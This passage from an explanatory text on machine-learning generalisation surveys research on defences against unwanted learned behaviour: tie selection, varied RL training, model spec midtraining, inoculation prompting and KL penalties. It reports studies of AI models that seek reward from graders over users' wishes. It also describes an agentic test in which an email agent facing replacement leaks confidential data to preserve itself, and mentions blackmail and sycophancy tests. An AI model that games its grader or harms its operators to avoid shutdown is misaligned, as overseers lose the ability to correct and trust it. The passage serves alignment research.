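Training on a tie has no effect when the margin m is 0, meaning the model is already indifferent. If the differences d are normally distributed and some further assumptions hold, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 4 then has about 31 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.5. Computing the margins only requires running the trained model and its reference model on the candidate pairs. In experiments that ranged from linear models to language models, choosing ties by rules of this kind required fewer ties than random choice to reduce reliance on irrelevant features by about the same amount.

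These experiments provide little evidence about features nobody has noticed. Moya and colleagues made their ties by applying a known transformation to the irrelevant features of preferred responses, and in the hotel experiment the researchers had decided themselves which details were irrelevant.

Training on ties also depends on annotators judging equality correctly. If they unconsciously treat 40 extra words as worth one point of quality, they will rate an answer with 40 words of padding as equal to a shorter one that is a point better. Training on that tie gives w_q = 2w_ℓ, which reproduces the annotators' bias.

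### Varied training and the grader

A more familiar remedy is to vary the training data. For example, three different language tags were enough to keep a model following a fourth. In reinforcement learning, however, variety may also encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

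Training in more environments can favour reward-seeking over habits that suit only one environment. Suppose there is enough compute for 10,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, training can reinforce a habit suited to that environment 10,000 times, and reward-seeking just as often. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, training can reinforce each local habit at most 100 times, but it can still reinforce reward-seeking 10,000 times.

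*Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, similarly finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. The boundary is close to a straight line when starting probability and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning, whereas a model with an unrelated goal would first have to work out that a high score serves that goal.

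Training a model in varied environments eliminates rules that fail when something changes. It does not eliminate the rule "do what the grader rewards", because every environment has a grader. This is not an argument for narrow training, since "do what the user wants" also works across environments. But where the grader and the user disagree, training favours the behaviour the grader scores higher, because that score is the reward.

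The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 deferred more to the grader as one training run progressed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project posted on the forum LessWrong, reports no such effect using the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models were trained differently, so both results may be right. Neither study tested the prediction itself, because neither compared varied training with narrow training.

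### Documents that explain the examples

If two general strategies fit the data equally well, the model's starting point can determine which one it learns. Trainers can change that starting point through *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models at this stage on synthetic documents about a *model spec*, a developer's description of how its model should behave.

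Their simplest experiment used chats in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences fit a general liking for affordable things or for American things, or just a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese data.

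The copies generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper and more accessible items in subjects such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and on general instruction data, but not on the cheese data, showed these values less strongly.

Bayes' rule, which explained the 19th-century bird names, can also explain why the documents and the cheese data work best together. Suppose the odds before any of this training are 1 for valuing affordability, 1 for valuing America and 98 for ordinary behaviour, ignoring the possibility that the model learns only a preference for certain cheeses. Suppose also that the cheese data are 20 times as likely under either value as under ordinary behaviour.

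| Training | Affordability : America : ordinary | Probability of affordability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 1 : 98 | 1% |
| Cheese only | 20 : 20 : 98 | 14% |
| Documents only | 10 : 1 : 89 | 10% |
| Documents, then cheese | 200 : 20 : 89 | 65% |

The documents are evidence for one value over the other, and the cheese data are evidence for both values over ordinary behaviour. These invented numbers reproduce the pattern in the experiment, though real training may not follow Bayes' rule.

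Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem. The test has a model work as a company's email agent and discover that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data were ordinary single-turn conversations that followed the spec, with no tools or emails.

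With both stages, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. With fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning about the spec, but without the documents, the rates were 48% and 14%, respectively. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B also needed about 40 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same performance.

The test differed from the fine-tuning conversations more in format than in subject, because both the spec and the test were about self-preservation. The advantage of midtraining also shrank with more fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning, the models with and without midtraining both approached zero harmful actions. The researchers warn that the method may add little after extensive reasoning training, though a harder test might still have shown a difference.

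Another experiment compared specs that shared the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with explanations. Both additions reduced harmful actions. They also reduced cases in which a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify doing harm:

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
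|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

### When midtraining has little effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much weaker effect from a different kind of document. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose an aligned action and another on the same number about AIs that choose a misaligned one, and omitted this stage for the third. The documents included invented news stories, research papers and film plots. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and question answering, without safety training.

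On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. The two midtrained models scored similarly on five of the seven chat tests. The model that had read about aligned AIs did better on the test of blackmail, and the one that had read about misaligned AIs did better on the test of concern for human well-being. On agentic tests, where models use tools to carry out tasks, the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

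On the chat tests, both midtrained models scored at least as high as the model trained on neither set of documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more salient, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. If so, the models learned what the two sets had in common rather than how they differed.

| | Model spec midtraining | OpenAI's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | a spec and the reasons for it | fictional AIs making good or bad choices |
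| Amount | 41 million tokens | about 340 million tokens |
| Next stage | conversations that follow the spec | reasoning training without safety training |
| Effect on agentic tests | large | no significant difference |

The most important difference is probably the training stage that follows the documents. Li and colleagues fell far short of the combined result with documents alone, and OpenAI's models had documents but no later examples of the behaviour they described. This case is the third row of the Bayesian table. A shortage of documents seems a less likely explanation because OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens, although the models were different and OpenAI lists the amount of documents as a possible limitation.

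Reasoning training may also have changed what the documents taught. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how common a behaviour becomes during reinforcement learning. Let π be the share of responses that show the behaviour, L = ln(π/(1 − π)) its log-odds, and g its advantage in reward over the alternatives, in standard deviations. Then

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2c\,g\,\pi(1-\pi),$$

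where c is a constant of the training recipe. As in the earlier model of a mixture of policies, behaviour that earns more reward gains ground. Behaviour that makes no difference to the reward stays as common as it was. Since π(1 − π) is 0.02 for a behaviour in 2% of responses and 0.16 for one in 20%, the second gains log-odds eight times as fast for the same advantage. Beam's developers found that the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning did predict its behaviour afterwards, but that the frequencies could change dramatically, and that taking g into account improved the predictions.

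According to this formula, midtraining should have a lasting effect on behaviour that later rewards don't depend on. OpenAI's result doesn't fit this neatly. Mathematics and coding tasks don't directly reward good behaviour in a chat, so g should have been near zero and the differences between the models should have lasted. Instead, scores on all but one of the chat tests rose during reinforcement learning. Training on reasoning must have affected behaviour in chats in a way that a separate g for each behaviour doesn't capture.

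A team at Google DeepMind adapted model spec midtraining to Gemini 3 Flash, using documents that describe Gemini's supposed traits. They tested the model on four kinds of situation unlike the fine-tuning data, including long conversations with a simulated client who has delusions. Fine-tuning on example chats improved all four results, by varying amounts. Midtraining improved most of them, often adding to the gains from fine-tuning.

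This result took the team many weeks, and early attempts often severely damaged the model's other abilities. Starting from a pretrained model instead of one that had already learned to chat seemed to help. The early midtrained models could also list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, much as some models in the last section could state a function but not compute it.

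To teach the model to take appropriate initiative, the team wrote chat examples in which it asked for clarification of vague questions. The model then asked for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?". Each example was sensible, but together they also fitted the rule "always ask". The team then had a language model search batches of the data for patterns that recurred too often. Filtering out examples that opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise reduced such openings from 52% to 41% of the trained model's responses, so some of the habit evidently came from elsewhere.

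### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompts, not the responses. Suppose the answers in a dataset are playful and in French, and the trainer wants the model to learn only the French. The trainer adds the instruction "Give a playful response to the following message" to each question during training and leaves it out when the model is in use.

The idea is that the model can already be playful on request, so when the prompt includes the request, training has little left to teach it about playfulness. For a response with probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the response's score has size 1 − p. If playfulness has a probability of 0.1 by default and 0.9 on request, the request reduces the gradient towards playfulness from 0.9 to 0.1. The gradient towards French does not change. Similarly, training on insecure code that users had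 asked for did not cause emergent misalignment, since writing it on request did not require a malicious assistant.

The instruction appears in every training example, so a model may learn "answer playfully in French when this sentence is present" and do neither when the sentence is absent. It will then be less playful in the test, which looks like successful inoculation, but a random sentence might have had the same effect. The flamingo prompt, which made broad misalignment depend on a nonsense phrase, is an extreme case.

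To check this, researchers repeated experiments from two inoculation papers across seven setups. They compared the usual fixed instruction with thousands of rewordings of it, and with fixed sentences unrelated to the behaviour, such as a fact about the planet Venus.

With the French and playful data, the fixed instruction suppressed both traits. Rewording it restored most of the French and only a little of the playfulness, as a trainer would want, but in most of the other setups rewording also brought back the unwanted trait. When the training data was insecure code, one irrelevant sentence substantially reduced broad misalignment, and rewording the inoculation prompt removed its benefit entirely. Without any inoculation, training under Qwen's default system prompt and testing under "You are a helpful assistant" also reduced the misalignment.

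Irrelevant sentences did not always suppress what the model learned. When the model was trained on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, adding irrelevant sentences made both traits carry over more strongly to ordinary chats. Dependence on a fixed prompt does not explain this increase.

The researchers also found that inoculation prompting can seem more effective than it is when the prompt asks for everything in the training responses. For example, the prompt may request harmful medical advice when the responses consist of harmful medical advice. The loss is then low from the start, so the model learns very little, whether wanted or unwanted.

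They concluded that part of the measured benefit comes from the change of prompt between training and testing, but could not say how much. The share seemed to vary a lot between setups. Most of their results come from one training run each, with fairly weak models. In future experiments, training with an irrelevant but equally fixed sentence would be a better baseline than training with no added sentence, because it has the same change of prompt without the request.

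### Penalties for changing other behaviour

Trainers can add a penalty that raises the loss when the model departs from its original behaviour, like the KL penalty that confined bad medical advice to medical questions. They can do this without knowing which wrong function the model might learn. But the penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones, so how much useful learning it prevents depends on which prompts it covers.

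Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, applied the penalty to the fine-tuning examples themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and on subtly harmful answers about law, medicine and security. The penalty greatly reduced broad misalignment.

They also tested it on harmless tasks, including arithmetic with the symbols swapped. In an easy version, + meant multiplication and × meant addition, so 4 + 2 was 8. In the hardest version, all four symbols had new meanings. The penalty made tasks of this kind hard to learn, because a model can only learn them by departing from its original answers on the examples the penalty covers. Raising an answer's probability to 0.99 produces a KL divergence of about 0.6 if it starts at 0.5, but about 6.8 if it starts at 0.001, as it might when the symbols have new meanings.

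Two other defences did not have this drawback, but they did not prevent the misalignment either. One penalised changes in the network's activations, and the other, SafeLoRA, adjusted the weights after training to bring them closer to a direction associated with safety.

Applying the penalty to *other* prompts avoids a direct conflict with the task. Another team tried this on Qwen3-8B, training the model on bad medical advice while applying a KL penalty on about 300 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. They compared seven methods, and the KL penalty combined narrow learning with general good behaviour better than the more elaborate methods did. It also worked better than adding the same 300 examples to the training data. With every method, there was still a trade-off between learning the task and keeping the model aligned.

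Adding examples differs from penalising changes on them when the responses come from another source, as the 300 responses did. The model learns to imitate the added responses, including their quirks of style, whereas the KL penalty discourages differences between the trained model's probabilities and the original model's. The two methods would be much closer if the original model had written the responses, because the average loss on them would then be a KL divergence plus a constant.

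The same team showed that the result depends heavily on the choice of protected prompts. They trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisors, with some prompts in which a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always right, so the data fitted both "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user". The trained model became more inclined to confirm wrong answers, even about medicine and capital cities. Only examples of correcting users about divisors stopped it from agreeing with wrong divisors, as examples about capitals were not enough.

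Similar limits appeared in a toy task, where the model had to name a colour based on a point's position and a trigger word. After the model had learned the task perfectly, further training swapped two colours when the trigger word was about positive emotions. The model then gave wrong answers for every other category of trigger word too. Adding examples with one word from another category corrected the answers for that word and hardly any others. With five words from that category, the correction began to spread to categories absent from the added examples.

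Kaczér and colleagues also tried mixing ordinary instruction data into the fine-tuning set. This reduced misalignment without interfering with the swapped arithmetic, but larger amounts led to more incoherent answers. In the ICML 2026 version of the study, they got their best overall results by choosing the added examples according to the gap in *perplexity* between an aligned and a misaligned model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. A large gap means the two models assign very different probabilities to the text, so training on it can favour one model's behaviour over the other's. Measuring the gap requires a misaligned model, so someone must already have trained one.
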